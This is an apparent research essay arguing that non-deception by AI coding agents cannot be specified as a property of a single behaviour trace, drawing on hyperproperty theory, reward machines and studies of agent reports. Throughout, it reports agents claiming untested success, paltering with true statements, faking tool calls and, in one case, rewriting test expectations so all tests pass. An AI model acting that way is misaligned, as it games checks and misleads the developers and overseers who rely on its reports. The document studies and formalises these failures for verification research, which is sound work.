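# Why Non-Deception Cannot Be Stated as a Property of a Single Behavior Trace

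## Traces, sets of traces and what it means to deceive

A trace is a sequence of observed facts and events that records one run of a system, such as the log of a program from start to finish. A trace property is a rule that an auditor can check against one trace without looking at any others. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because the log of one run shows whether that run broke it. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct against written requirements, has a mature theory of such rules. Non-deception is the requirement that an agent not deceive those it communicates with. The agent's messages are in the log, but whether non-deception is a trace property depends on what a trace can record and on what it means to deceive someone.

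### A coding agent reports on its tests

The question matters in practice for coding agents, which are programs built on large language models that edit files and run commands for a software developer. The developer rarely follows each step and relies on the agent's closing report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They also collected 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after developers challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the task's success. In one session, an agent tried to repair a database start-up routine and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine was discarding every piece of SQL because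 each began with a comment.

The running example is a simplified version of this situation. An agent changes some code, runs the tests, reads the log and sends the developer a message, and the developer reacts.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Some values |
|---|---|---|
| x | the fact: whether the delivered code passes its tests | pass, fail |
| o | the evidence: the test log that the agent saw | all passed, one failed, a log cut off halfway |
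| m | the message | "the tests passed", "one test fails" |
| s | the stakes: what the agent gains or loses by the developer's reaction | a reward for accepted work, nothing |
| r | the hearer's response | merges the code, reruns the tests, sends it back |

The fact x and the evidence o need separate letters because a log can be incomplete or out of date. An ordinary session log contains o and m, and often r. It contains x only if somebody tests the delivered code properly, and it may contain nothing about s.

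### Rules on one trace

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a run as a trace, an infinite sequence of states (if the run stops, its last state repeats forever). A system is the set T of all the traces it can produce. A trace property is a set P of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it when every trace the system can produce is allowed (T ⊆ P). They leave open what a state contains, so a modeller who can find out the agent's stakes or beliefs can include them in the trace.

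The usual language for rules of this kind is linear temporal logic, which Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, sets out in a page. Each step of the trace carries a set of basic propositions that are true at that step, and the logic adds operators for time. Let *pass* be true when a test run passes, and *claim* when the agent reports that the tests passed, with at most one such event per step. The rule "never report that the tests passed unless a test run has passed" then becomes

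(¬claim) **W** pass

where **W** is the "weak until" operator: the left side holds at every step until the right side comes true, or holds forever if the right side never does. So the agent may stay silent about success for as long as it likes, but a claim that comes before any passing run breaks the rule. Nothing the agent does afterwards can mend the breach. This makes the rule a safety property, in the technical sense that some finite stretch of the trace already proves the violation, whatever follows.

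As it stands the rule is too lenient, since one early pass licenses every later claim, even after the agent has rewritten the code. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, contains a case of exactly this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, yet the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. A second clause closes the gap:

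**G**(edit → ((¬claim) **W** pass))

**G** means "at every step", so after each edit the ban on claims applies again until a new test run passes. With enough clauses like this, an engineer can set quite a demanding standard for accurate reporting and still check it on one log.

A trainer can also reward an agent for following such a rule by using a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a finite automaton that processes a run step by step and outputs rewards. It has a start state and, in its simple form, a table that gives the next state and a reward for each state and each set of currently true propositions. A labelling function supplies these propositions by translating each raw step of the environment into high-level events. In the paper's example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on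 the decorations, and the machine needs one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee".

The test rule also needs two working states, *unverified* and *verified*. A passing test moves the machine from *unverified* to *verified*, and an edit moves it back. A claim ends the run, with a reward of 1 if the machine is in *verified* and 0 if it is in *unverified*. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant with an accepting and a rejecting state, so the machine sorts finished runs into successes and failures, much as a trace property does.

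Because its memory is finite, a reward machine cannot distinguish histories by, for instance, how many times the agent has visited a place, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note. The labels are a bigger worry here. Parac and colleagues point out that most work on learning these machines assumes perfect event detection, while real sensors and classifiers make mistakes, and mistaken labels lead to wrong machines. A test runner can supply the label *pass* fairly reliably, but it is much less obvious what would supply the label "the developer now believes something false".

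### Rules on a set of traces

Some requirements on a system cannot be checked from a single run. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a goal. One trace shows whether the robot reached it, but checking whether it took the shortest route requires comparing that trace with the others that reach the goal. Similarly, "the mean response time in each run is under a second" is a trace property, but "the mean over all runs is under a second" is not, because a slow run may be acceptable if slow runs are rare.

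Clarkson and Schneider call the wider class hyperproperties. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of allowed systems, and a system T satisfies it when T ∈ **H**. A trace property P requires only that T ⊆ P, so each run can be checked on its own, whereas under a hyperproperty whether a run is acceptable may depend on which other runs exist. Every trace property P corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

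The standard example comes from computer security. Noninterference is the rule that secret inputs make no difference to what an outside observer sees. In the version that Finkbeiner attributes to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), a low-security observer must see exactly what she would have seen had the high-security user done nothing. If she sees the output 1, the record of that run cannot show whether the output would have been 1 without the secret input. Checking this requires a second run with the same public inputs but without the secret one. The 2008 version of Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* accordingly describes a violation as a pair of traces that have the same public inputs but look different to the observer, where one of the traces has no secret inputs.

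In another of their examples, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs be independent of secrets. If some of its runs are removed so that it always outputs the secret bit, the smaller system leaks the secret and violates the policy, although each of its runs was also a run of the original. Removing runs from a system that satisfies a trace property can never make it violate that property, because if every run in a set is allowed, so is every run in any subset.

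Some hyperproperties are still easy to refute. A hyperproperty is 2-safety if two finite runs are always enough to prove a violation, whatever other runs the system has. One example is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that start out alike for a public user keep looking alike to her. Clarkson and Schneider show that an engineer can check a 2-safety requirement as an ordinary safety property of a doubled system, in which two copies run in parallel and each step of the trace records a pair of states. Whether one trace is too little therefore always depends on whether it comes from the original system or the doubled one.

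Some comparisons between runs are not 2-safety properties. Noninterference for nondeterministic systems requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. No finite set of runs can refute this, because the missing third run might still appear. HyperLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic that quantifies over traces, can express both kinds of requirement.

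### What deceiving someone takes

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to define deception. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, examines seven candidate definitions. Under Thomas Carson's, which suits software agents best, a speaker deceives a hearer if and only if the speaker intentionally causes the hearer to believe something false that the speaker does not believe to be true. The traditional definition is narrower because it requires the speaker to believe that the thing is false. Carson's also covers a man who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, persuades a woman that it is, and turns out to be wrong. An agent that reports a pass without having looked at the test log is in much the same position.

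The definition has four parts, and they come apart in practice.

"Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", so a speaker deceives a hearer only if the hearer ends up with a false belief. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, imagines an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a carpenter and sees through the lie. The agent has lied but has not deceived the customer. The false belief also need not be what the speaker said. Suppose a woman is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for a fortnight, which suggests that she hasn't seen him, and doesn't mention that she had a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter.

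Coding agents can produce something very similar. In a transcript from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in language-model agents, an agent identifies a defect but leaves the faulty file unchanged. It then runs the visible tests, which pass, and reports "All tests passing". That run satisfies both temporal rules above, but a developer who takes the report to mean that the defect is gone still forms a false belief from a true sentence.

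Whether a statement deceives also depends on how the hearer takes it. In an old joke, a traveller to Pinsk tells a suspicious companion that he is going to Pinsk, expecting the companion to conclude that he is going to Minsk. The same true statement would have informed a trusting companion.

Whether a false report is deceptive depends on what the speaker believed. If x is *fail* and m is "the tests passed", the report is false, but the agent may have misread o, or o may have been wrong. The agent with the database routine could also have believed its entire report. Yang and colleagues do not need to determine what the agent believed, since they measure whether the records support a claim.

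Steffi tells Paul about a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. She has caused a false belief that she does not share, but she did not intend to. Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, count such unintended cases as deception. Similarly, an agent may write "the tests passed" about the unit tests to a developer who takes it to cover the whole suite. The agent may have misled the developer unintentionally, as Steffi misled Paul, or it may be paltering, which means using a true statement to mislead on purpose, and the message is identical in both cases.

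To be deceived, the hearer must hold the false belief because of what the speaker did. In Heidenreich's example, an estate agent dresses like an expert to impress a customer, but he has not deceived her, because her belief in his expertise rests entirely on what a friend told her. Many authors add that the speaker must cause the belief through evidence. On this view, making a man believe in vampires by operating on his brain is not deception, but writing a fraudulent book that convinces him is. In the running example, a developer who had already decided that the code was fine and never opened the message m formed no belief because of it.

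Heidenreich's review lists logical operators that put the four parts on one line. Write B for "believes", I for "intends" and E for "brings about", with *a* for the agent and *h* for the hearer. Carson's definition is then roughly

E*ₐ*B*ₕ*p ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬B*ₐ*p ∧ I*ₐ*B*ₕ*p

Of these four terms, only ¬p concerns the state of the code, and an ordinary log may be enough to show whether it holds. The other three concern what two parties believe, what one of them intends, and what caused what.

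Researchers who measure agents' honesty often deliberately avoid judging intent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting work in a final response that the agent's own transcript contradicts, and stresses that this "requires no inference about intent". Across 1,140 file-review runs by twelve models, agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A checker can identify overclaiming from a single transcript and its final response, though the check is not purely mechanical because a language model judged the wording of the responses. But overclaiming only partly overlaps with deception. An agent may overclaim because it honestly misread a log, and it can also deceive by paltering,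 which means misleading with true statements, without saying anything its transcript contradicts.

The question is whether there is a set of allowed traces, each recording the evidence o, message m and response r from one run, such that an agent stays inside the set exactly when it never deceives. If there is, non-deception is the same kind of constraint as the temporal rules and reward machines, and we still need to find the right clauses and reliable labels. If not, we need to know what is missing. It might be further facts about the same run (such as x or s), other runs to compare it with, an account of what the hearer could know, or an experiment that tests whether changing s by hand changes m.

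## One trace, several verdicts: the argument in full

No set of traces defines non-deception. The proof uses the fact that a system satisfies a trace property when each of its traces does. So if every trace of a deceptive agent is also a trace of some innocent agent, the deceptive agent satisfies any trace property that all innocent agents satisfy.

### The closure argument

Treat a system as the set of traces it can produce, and suppose a set P of allowed traces captures non-deception, so that a system T never deceives exactly when T ⊆ P. Let A and B be two systems that never deceive. Then P contains every trace in A ∪ B. Now let D be a system whose traces all occur in A or B. Then D ⊆ P, so D counts as non-deceptive. If D does deceive, P does not capture non-deception, and by the same argument neither does any other set.

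The argument holds whether P is written as a formula in linear temporal logic, a reward machine, or the yes-or-no verdict of a language model that reads one transcript at a time. Adding states or using a better judge won't help. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) describes this limit for automata. An automaton processes one trace at a time, so to compare infinite traces it would have to carry an infinite amount of information from one to the next.

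The argument also has a converse. Mastroeni and Pasqua, in *Verifying Bounded Subset-Closed Hyperproperties*, give an exact test for whether a requirement on systems is really a trace property. Write **H** for the collection of allowed systems. Pool all their traces into one set, ⋃**H**, and form every system that uses only traces from the pool. The requirement is a trace property exactly when this produces no system that **H** lacked:

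℘(⋃**H**) = **H**

where ℘ means "all subsets of". The left side always includes the right, because every allowed system draws its traces from the pool. So the equation can fail only if some forbidden system consists entirely of traces that occur in allowed ones. Anyone who wants to show that non-deception is not a trace property has to find a system like that.

There are two places to look. Barbero and Yang (2026), in *Possible and Impossible Conditionals for Team Logics*, study logics that evaluate a formula on a whole set of cases at once. They call a formula flat if a set satisfies it exactly when each member does so alone. A formula is flat, they note, if and only if the empty set satisfies it and it survives both the removal of members from a set and the merging of two sets. The empty set is not a system, so a requirement that is not flat must break in one of the other two ways. Either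 an allowed system becomes forbidden when it loses some runs, or two allowed systems merge into a forbidden one. (Barbero and Yang assume finitely many cases. With infinitely many traces the requirement must survive the merging of infinitely many systems at once, since "the system has only finitely many traces" survives every merger of two systems and is still no rule on single traces. The examples below are all finite.)

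### What the hearer makes of the message

For now, we set intent aside and consider only whether the developer ends up with a false belief. Each trace records only the fact x and the message m, shortened to "pass" or "fail". Four traces are possible, and three systems built from them are enough for the proof.

| System | Message when the code passes | Message when the code fails | Does it mislead a developer who knows the system? |
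|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "pass" | "fail" | never |
| Reversed-code | "fail" | "pass" | never |
| Always-pass | "pass" | "pass" | whenever the code fails |

The developer knows which system she is using, and she assumes that the code passes unless the message rules that out. She believes the truthful system's messages and reverses those of the reversed-code system, so she is right every time with both. The always-pass system's message rules nothing out, so she still assumes that the code passes, and she is wrong whenever it fails. But the always-pass system has only two traces, (pass, "pass"), which also occurs in the truthful system, and (fail, "pass"), which also occurs in the reversed-code system. Any property that holds for every trace of the two harmless systems therefore also holds for every trace of the misleading one.

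Real logs contain traces of the form (fail, "pass"). In *Agents of Chaos*, a study of language-model agents that ran in February 2026, agents in several cases reported completing a task when the state of the underlying system contradicted the report. Such a log proves that the report was false by the ordinary meaning of its words, but not that anyone came to believe something false.

Conventions like the reversed code are common in computing. A Unix program signals success with the exit code 0, which many programming languages treat as "false", and this misleads nobody who knows the convention. Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) defines lying in terms of the accepted meanings of messages, and deception in terms of how the audience interprets them. Under these definitions, the reversed-code system lies in every run, because it uses "pass" and "fail" contrary to their accepted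 meanings, but it never deceives a developer who knows the code.

Four traces make 15 non-empty systems, and this developer goes wrong only in systems where the same message occurs with both facts. Seven systems have that fault and eight don't. The eight include all four single-trace systems, so the pool ⋃**H** contains every trace. The only trace property that all eight harmless systems satisfy is therefore the one that allows every trace, and the seven misleading systems satisfy it too. In all eight harmless systems, the message determines the fact. Logicians express this kind of condition with a formula called the dependence atom, which Gutsfeld, Ohrem and colleagues (2021) explain in *Temporal Team Semantics Revisited* as the statement that some variables functionally determine others within a given set.

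If both facts can arise and the system answers each with one fixed message, the condition amounts to "every run is truthful, or every run is reversed". Each half of that condition is a trace property, but the whole is not, because the same half must hold for every run. If the choice could differ from run to run, all four traces would be allowed. *A Remark on the Expressivity of Asynchronous TeamLTL and HyperLTL* (2024) contains a general result of this kind. TeamLTL is a temporal logic that evaluates formulas on sets of traces. Its asynchronous form is flat, meaning that a set satisfies a formula exactly when each trace in it does. Adding an "or" that applies to the set as a whole makes the logic no longer flat, although a set that satisfies a formula still does so after traces are removed.

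A fair objection to the always-pass example is that the message did not cause the developer's mistake, because she already thought that the code passed before she read it. Many definitions of deception require the speaker to cause the false belief. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay about signalling games, puts this requirement in numerical terms, tentatively counting a signal as deceptive if it benefits the sender and makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate, as measured by the logarithm of the probability the receiver gives to the true state. A message that is always the same does not change the receiver's probabilities, so the always-pass system deceives nobody by this measure.

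A small change to the example answers the objection. Suppose the developer initially gives the code a 50% chance of passing, and the agent tells the truth except that it reports one failure in five as a pass. When she reads "pass", she should put the chance of a pass at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If the code has failed, the message has lowered the probability she gives to the truth from 50% to about 17%. Two of this system's three traces occur in the truthful system, and the third, (fail, "pass"), occurs in the reversed-code system, so the closure argument also applies under the stricter definition.

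### The same step for noninterference

Clarkson and Schneider take the same step with noninterference, most clearly in the version for nondeterministic systems, which requires that for any two traces the system also has a third that combines them. A system with just three traces, t₁, t₂ and the t₃ that combines them, can satisfy this policy. Removing t₃ makes the system violate it, even though t₁ and t₂ both belonged to a system that satisfied it. Clarkson and Schneider use this example to show that removing traces can break the policy, but by the closure argument it also shows that the policy is not a trace property.

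The developer's case fails at the other point. Under noninterference, a run is acceptable because a partner run exists, whereas in the reporting example, (fail, "pass") is harmless until (pass, "pass") joins it in the same system. If the message determines the fact in a system, it still does after runs are removed, but it may not after two such systems are merged. The same is true of observational determinism, which Clarkson and Schneider give as an example of a requirement that survives the removal of runs but is not a trace property. An engineer can repair a system that leaks secrets by adding the missing runs, at least under the nondeterministic version of noninterference, but adding runs to a misleading reporter never helps because the pair of runs that makes its message ambiguous is still there.

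### Rules that are strict enough

An engineer can still use a trace property to guarantee that the agent never misleads this developer. The rule "report a pass only when the code passes, and a failure only when it fails" allows only the traces (pass, "pass") and (fail, "fail"), so in any system that follows it, the developer can tell from the message whether the code passes. The software specification newsletter Computer Things recommends the same approach for hyperproperties in general, which is to find an ordinary property that implies the one you want. It calls this cheating and warns that the method can miss some bugs.

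But such a rule also rejects some harmless systems. The same happens when an engineer replaces a limit on the mean response time over all runs with a limit on the longest response time in each run, a trace property that Clarkson and Schneider mention as an approximation. The stricter limit rejects a system that is slow once in a thousand runs, even if its mean response time is acceptable. The rule for truthful reports likewise rejects the reversed-code system.

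A trace property is safe if it allows no misleading system. No single safe property allows every system that other safe properties allow. Such a property would have to allow both the truthful system and the reversed-code system, because each is allowed by some safe property. Together these two systems contain all four traces, so the property would also allow the always-pass system, which is misleading.

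The engineer can instead choose among four safe rules, each of which would become unsafe if it allowed another trace. The first two are the truthful rule and the reversed rule. The third is "deliver only code that passes, and say what you like", which is sensible because a developer who knows that the code always passes can ignore the messages. The fourth is its useless counterpart, "deliver only code that fails". Choosing the truthful rule over the reversed one amounts to fixing what the words mean, and the four traces alone give no reason to fix it either way.

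A weaker rule, meant to catch only some offenders, also fails. A lemma by Finkbeiner and Hahn shows how to construct such a rule from any requirement that compares two or more runs of a system, by making every place in the comparison refer to the same run. If a system meets the requirement, each of its runs must pass the resulting test by itself. Our requirement is "if two runs have the same message, they have the same fact". When both places refer to one run, it becomes "if this run has the same message as itself, it has the same fact as itself", which is always true. An auditor with a single trace of x and m can therefore never prove that the system misleads a developer who knows the system.

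### Honest unless approval is at stake

To bring intent back in, we let each trace also record the stakes s, which are either nothing or the developer's approval of the work. The stakes-driven agent tells the truth when nothing is at stake and says "pass" whenever approval is. The template is a line in a script that prints "the tests passed" at the end of every session. A programmer put it there as a placeholder and forgot to replace it with the real result.

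| Stakes | Code | Truthful agent | Template | Stakes-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | passes | "pass" | "pass" | "pass" |
| nothing | fails | "fail" | "pass" | "fail" |
| approval | passes | "pass" | "pass" | "pass" |
| approval | fails | "fail" | "pass" | "pass" |

The stakes-driven agent shares three of its four traces with the truthful agent and the fourth, a false "pass" with approval at stake, with the template. The truthful agent deceives nobody. The template may well mislead people, but it has no aims, so it does not deceive anyone if deception requires intent. By the closure argument, if all traces of the truthful agent and the template satisfy a trace property, then all traces of the stakes-driven agent satisfy it too.

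This holds even though the trace records the stakes. The stakes-driven agent and the template differ in what they would have said if s had been different, and the trace records only what was said at the value s had in this run.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the template does not deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making a statement entails neither believing it nor intending the audience to believe it, so producing a statement does not by itself make the producer a deceiver. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a more exact account of intent from Ward and colleagues. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that the other policy would have been just as good if the outcome had been certain anyway. The stakes-driven agent meets this condition, because it could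 just as well have told the truth if the developer had been certain to believe that the code passed. Since the template never chose a policy, it had no intent to deceive in this sense.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, however, assesses intent at the level of design. If a vendor wrote the template to get faulty work accepted, the paper's approach would count the misleading as intentional, so the example needs a forgotten placeholder. Some readers will say that even a forgotten placeholder deceives, as philosophers who accept unintended deception do. For them only the effect on the hearer matters, and the reversed-code system can replace the template in the argument, because it too reports "pass" when the code fails and approval is at stake. The argument mainly needs the template in the opposite case, where the hearer's way of reading messages is fixed in advance and the reversed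 code is no longer harmless.

Evaluators of current agents have to deal with the stakes-driven pattern. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using language-model agents under pressure, gives its judge a run without pressure to compare with the run under pressure. It instructs the judge that passing a task does not prove honesty, that failing one does not prove deception, and that the run without pressure is a comparison and not an infallible answer key.

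### A stale log and a fresh log

The speaker's belief raises a different problem for traces that record only x and m. Two agents might both say "pass" in every run, although the code sometimes fails. The stale-log agent reads a test log from before the last edit, which always shows a full pass, and reports what it sees. The fresh-log agent reads an up-to-date log and reports a pass even when it sees a failure, to get its work accepted. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, distinguishes deception from hallucination by whether the behaviour is strategic. By that criterion, the stale-log agent's false reports would count as hallucination and the fresh-log agent's as deception.

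Both systems have the same set of traces on this record, {(pass, "pass"), (fail, "pass")}, so no rule based on the record can separate them. This is a worse problem than in the earlier examples, where the always-pass system has a different set of traces from the truthful and reversed-code systems, and a rule on whole sets can therefore single it out.

Adding the evidence o to the record removes the problem:

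| Agent | Traces when the record includes the log |
|---|---|
| Stale-log | (pass, all passed, "pass") and (fail, all passed, "pass") |
| Fresh-log | (pass, all passed, "pass") and (fail, one failed, "pass") |

Only the fresh-log agent now produces the trace (fail, one failed, "pass"). It violates an ordinary trace property, "never report a pass when the log in the same run shows a failure", while the other agent satisfies it. This assumes that both agents read their logs correctly. An agent that honestly misreads "one failed" leaves the same trace as the fresh-log agent, and the record would need to include something closer to the belief to tell those two apart.

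So the result depends on what a trace contains. The same is true in computer security, where Mastroeni and Pasqua note that a record of the states a program reaches is enough to express access control, while noninterference needs at least pairs of initial and final states. An extra entry in the record blocks the closure argument only if it makes some trace of the deceptive system differ from every trace of the innocent ones. Adding the log does this for the stale-log agent but not for the reversed-code system or the template, which also print "pass" next to a log that shows a failure. An entry for what the developer came to believe would separate the always-pass system from the reversed-code system, because the same false "pass" leaves her with a false belief in the first case and a true one in the second.

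## The view that a richer record makes one trace enough

The closure argument applies to a fixed record, so the natural reply is to add to the record. If a deceptive run and an innocent one look alike in the log, an engineer can find the entry that would distinguish them and start logging it, just as the test log distinguished the stale-log agent from the fresh-log agent. On this view, non-deception is an ordinary rule on single traces, but x and m contain too little information to state it. The record would also have to include the facts the report is about, the hearer's expectations, and the speaker's beliefs and aims.

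The view is attractive partly because breaches of one-trace prohibitions are easy to prove. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks which rules about programs a machine can settle with finite evidence. If a program must never perform some action, a record that ends with that action proves a breach, although no method can certify every safe program. If a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, no method can confirm every breach either, because one of the two reports may stop early and an observer cannot tell whether that program has finished or is just slow.

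### Rules about tests, files and sources

Many of the facts that a developer wants reported honestly can be recorded in a log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each coding agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs that claim passing tests without having run any. For claims about files read, a script can apply Smyth and colleagues' test, which counts a file as opened if the agent's tool output contains at least one line that occurs only in that file. A single log is also enough to refute the Qwen3.6 model's claim in *AgentSWE* that its web-research agent was validated, with all citations resolving, because a judge had reported no matching citations one round earlier.

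Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write a rule for sources in a first-order version of linear temporal logic. If *a* is the final answer and τ the trace, the rule is

∀e ∈ ent(*a*): e ∈ out(τ)

where ent(*a*) contains the identifiers, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(τ) contains those in the tool outputs. An agent that answers from memory breaks the rule even if it is right. In their tests, about half of the answers by the largest Qwen model were correct but unsupported in this sense. The rule is also too lenient in one respect, because a refusal names nothing and so satisfies it trivially. When the prompt told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the extra compliance came from refusals.

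How well such rules work depends heavily on the log. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs against five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". On one benchmark, the rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs contained no approvals, so every risky action looked like a breach. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the method's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express, and propose a log format with twelve fields.

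An engineer can also make the system produce the missing entries. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), rules may refer to the current state of a tool, and the software queries that state while the agent is writing its next call. A monitor built this way could run the tests itself and write x into the log. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) uses a simpler method. When a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this roughly tenfold and gave agents a fixed flag to write, which a simple text search can find.

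All this assumes the agent cannot write to the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### A reward machine for test reports

The two-state reward machine for the test rule did not distinguish a failed test from no test, and it gave no reward for admitting a failure. Adding a third state fixes both problems.

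The states are now *untested* (the start), *passed* and *failed*. An edit moves the machine to *untested*, and a test run moves it to *passed* or *failed* according to the result. The agent's report ends the run, and every step before it earns 0. The payoffs for the report could be:

| State at the time of the report | "the tests passed" | "a test fails" | "I have not tested this version" |
|---|---|---|---|
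| *untested* | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *passed* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *failed* | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose a run is labeled edit, fail, edit, pass, and then the report "the tests passed". The machine goes through *untested*, *failed*, *untested* and *passed*, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Without the last test run, the machine is still in *untested* when the agent reports, so the same report earns 0 and the admission earns 0.1.

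In every state, only an accurate report earns a reward, so the agent never gains by misdescribing its results. It gains by running the tests, since even a known failure earns more reward than an untested version, and it gains most by fixing the code. The finished runs with a reward above 0 form a set of allowed traces, so the rule is a trace property. Many temporal rules can also be converted into rewards. *Skill Machines* (2022) notes that regular fragments of linear temporal logic, such as safety rules, translate into reward machines that output 1 on accepting transitions and 0 otherwise.

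Some evidence suggests that rewards of this kind can change behaviour. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward half based on its score for following temporal rules. On two task patterns left out of training, the share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, and the compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80. But the tasks were synthetic chains of arithmetic tools and had little to do with honest reporting.

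Smyth and colleagues suspect that ordinary training penalises disclosure, because graders may rate a report that admits partial work below one that claims completion, although they did not test this. They note that OpenAI tried to correct an earlier model's false claims by training on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of the runs in which they had left files unopened, so rewarding admissions in one kind of task evidently does not guarantee them in another.

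### AgentPex and rules taken from the prompt

Writing rules by hand for every agent takes a lot of work. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a program that instead uses a language model to extract explicit rules from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's task. One such rule is "give no information that the user or the tools did not supply". Other calls to the model then score one trace from 0 to 100 against each group of rules. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on the rules marked as critical.

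Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline, retail and telecom customers. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all well behind current models. In one trace, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and got full marks on the benchmark. AgentPex scored the trace 85, partly because the agent reported success without looking up the reservations again to check.

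Of 58 Claude traces with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. But most of the breaches had no bearing on honesty. The most frequent, accounting for 449 of the 723 in the Claude traces, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Others more closely resemble the coding agent's report, such as doing sums in prose without the required calculator, or stating fabricated information, which GPT-4.1 did most often.

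The checks seem fairly reliable for explicit rules. Human annotators examined a small sample of 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged and found no false alarms. AgentPex is much weaker at detecting whether the task went wrong. Its score for the output rules separated failed from successful tasks with an area under the curve of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sharma and colleagues explain that a conversation often doesn't show a wrong entry in the database, and that AgentPex is most reliable for rules whose breach is "directly observable in the trace". A trace can show a good deal about whether a report is honest, but it doesn't show how the developer reads the report.

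### True reports that mislead

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a run that would earn the full reward from the machine above. An agent had to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The agent's tests gave 32 passes and one failure. It decided that the current behaviour was correct and reran the tests with what it called "correct expectations". This time it got 39 passes and no failures, and it reported that all tests passed. The external grader rejected the result. The report is true of the last test run in the log, but a developer would take it to mean that the pattern works.

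Yang and colleagues found similar cases in real sessions. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the developer's pull request was tracking. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check whose output listed an older version. Requiring the agent to run tests would not help much. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined four coding agents. The author could parse the tool calls of two of them, and those two had run the test suite before the final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims across the four agents.

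A defender of one-trace rules can answer each case by adding a clause, such as that the health check must name the version in the report, or that the push must reach the branch the developer asked for. A language model can apply such clauses without anyone writing them as formulas. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the preceding log, guided by a list of common discrepancies. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in 409 sampled reports, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a general request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 59.7%. So a single trace can reveal far more than the simple temporal rules detect, if the judge checks what each piece of evidence covers. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) also distinguishes having evidence from what that evidence covers. In one of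 its experiments, all 122 final verdicts were correct, yet 16 responses misreported facts and another 11 included judgements beyond their authorised scope.

Omissions are harder to handle than false claims. Among the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, 52.8% falsely claimed to be complete, and a further 27.5% didn't mention the gap. A rule against false claims catches only the first group. An engineer can also require the report to list every unopened file, which is still a trace property, but no report can list everything the agent did not do. Whether an omission misleads depends on what the reader takes for granted. *MCAIR* (2026) has the same dependence on the reader, because it counts a report as unfaithful if it "claims or strongly implies" that the agent completed a task it had not completed, and what a sentence implies depends on who reads it. *MCAIR* treats this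 as a mismatch between report and trace, not as evidence of intentional deception.

### A hearer with fixed expectations

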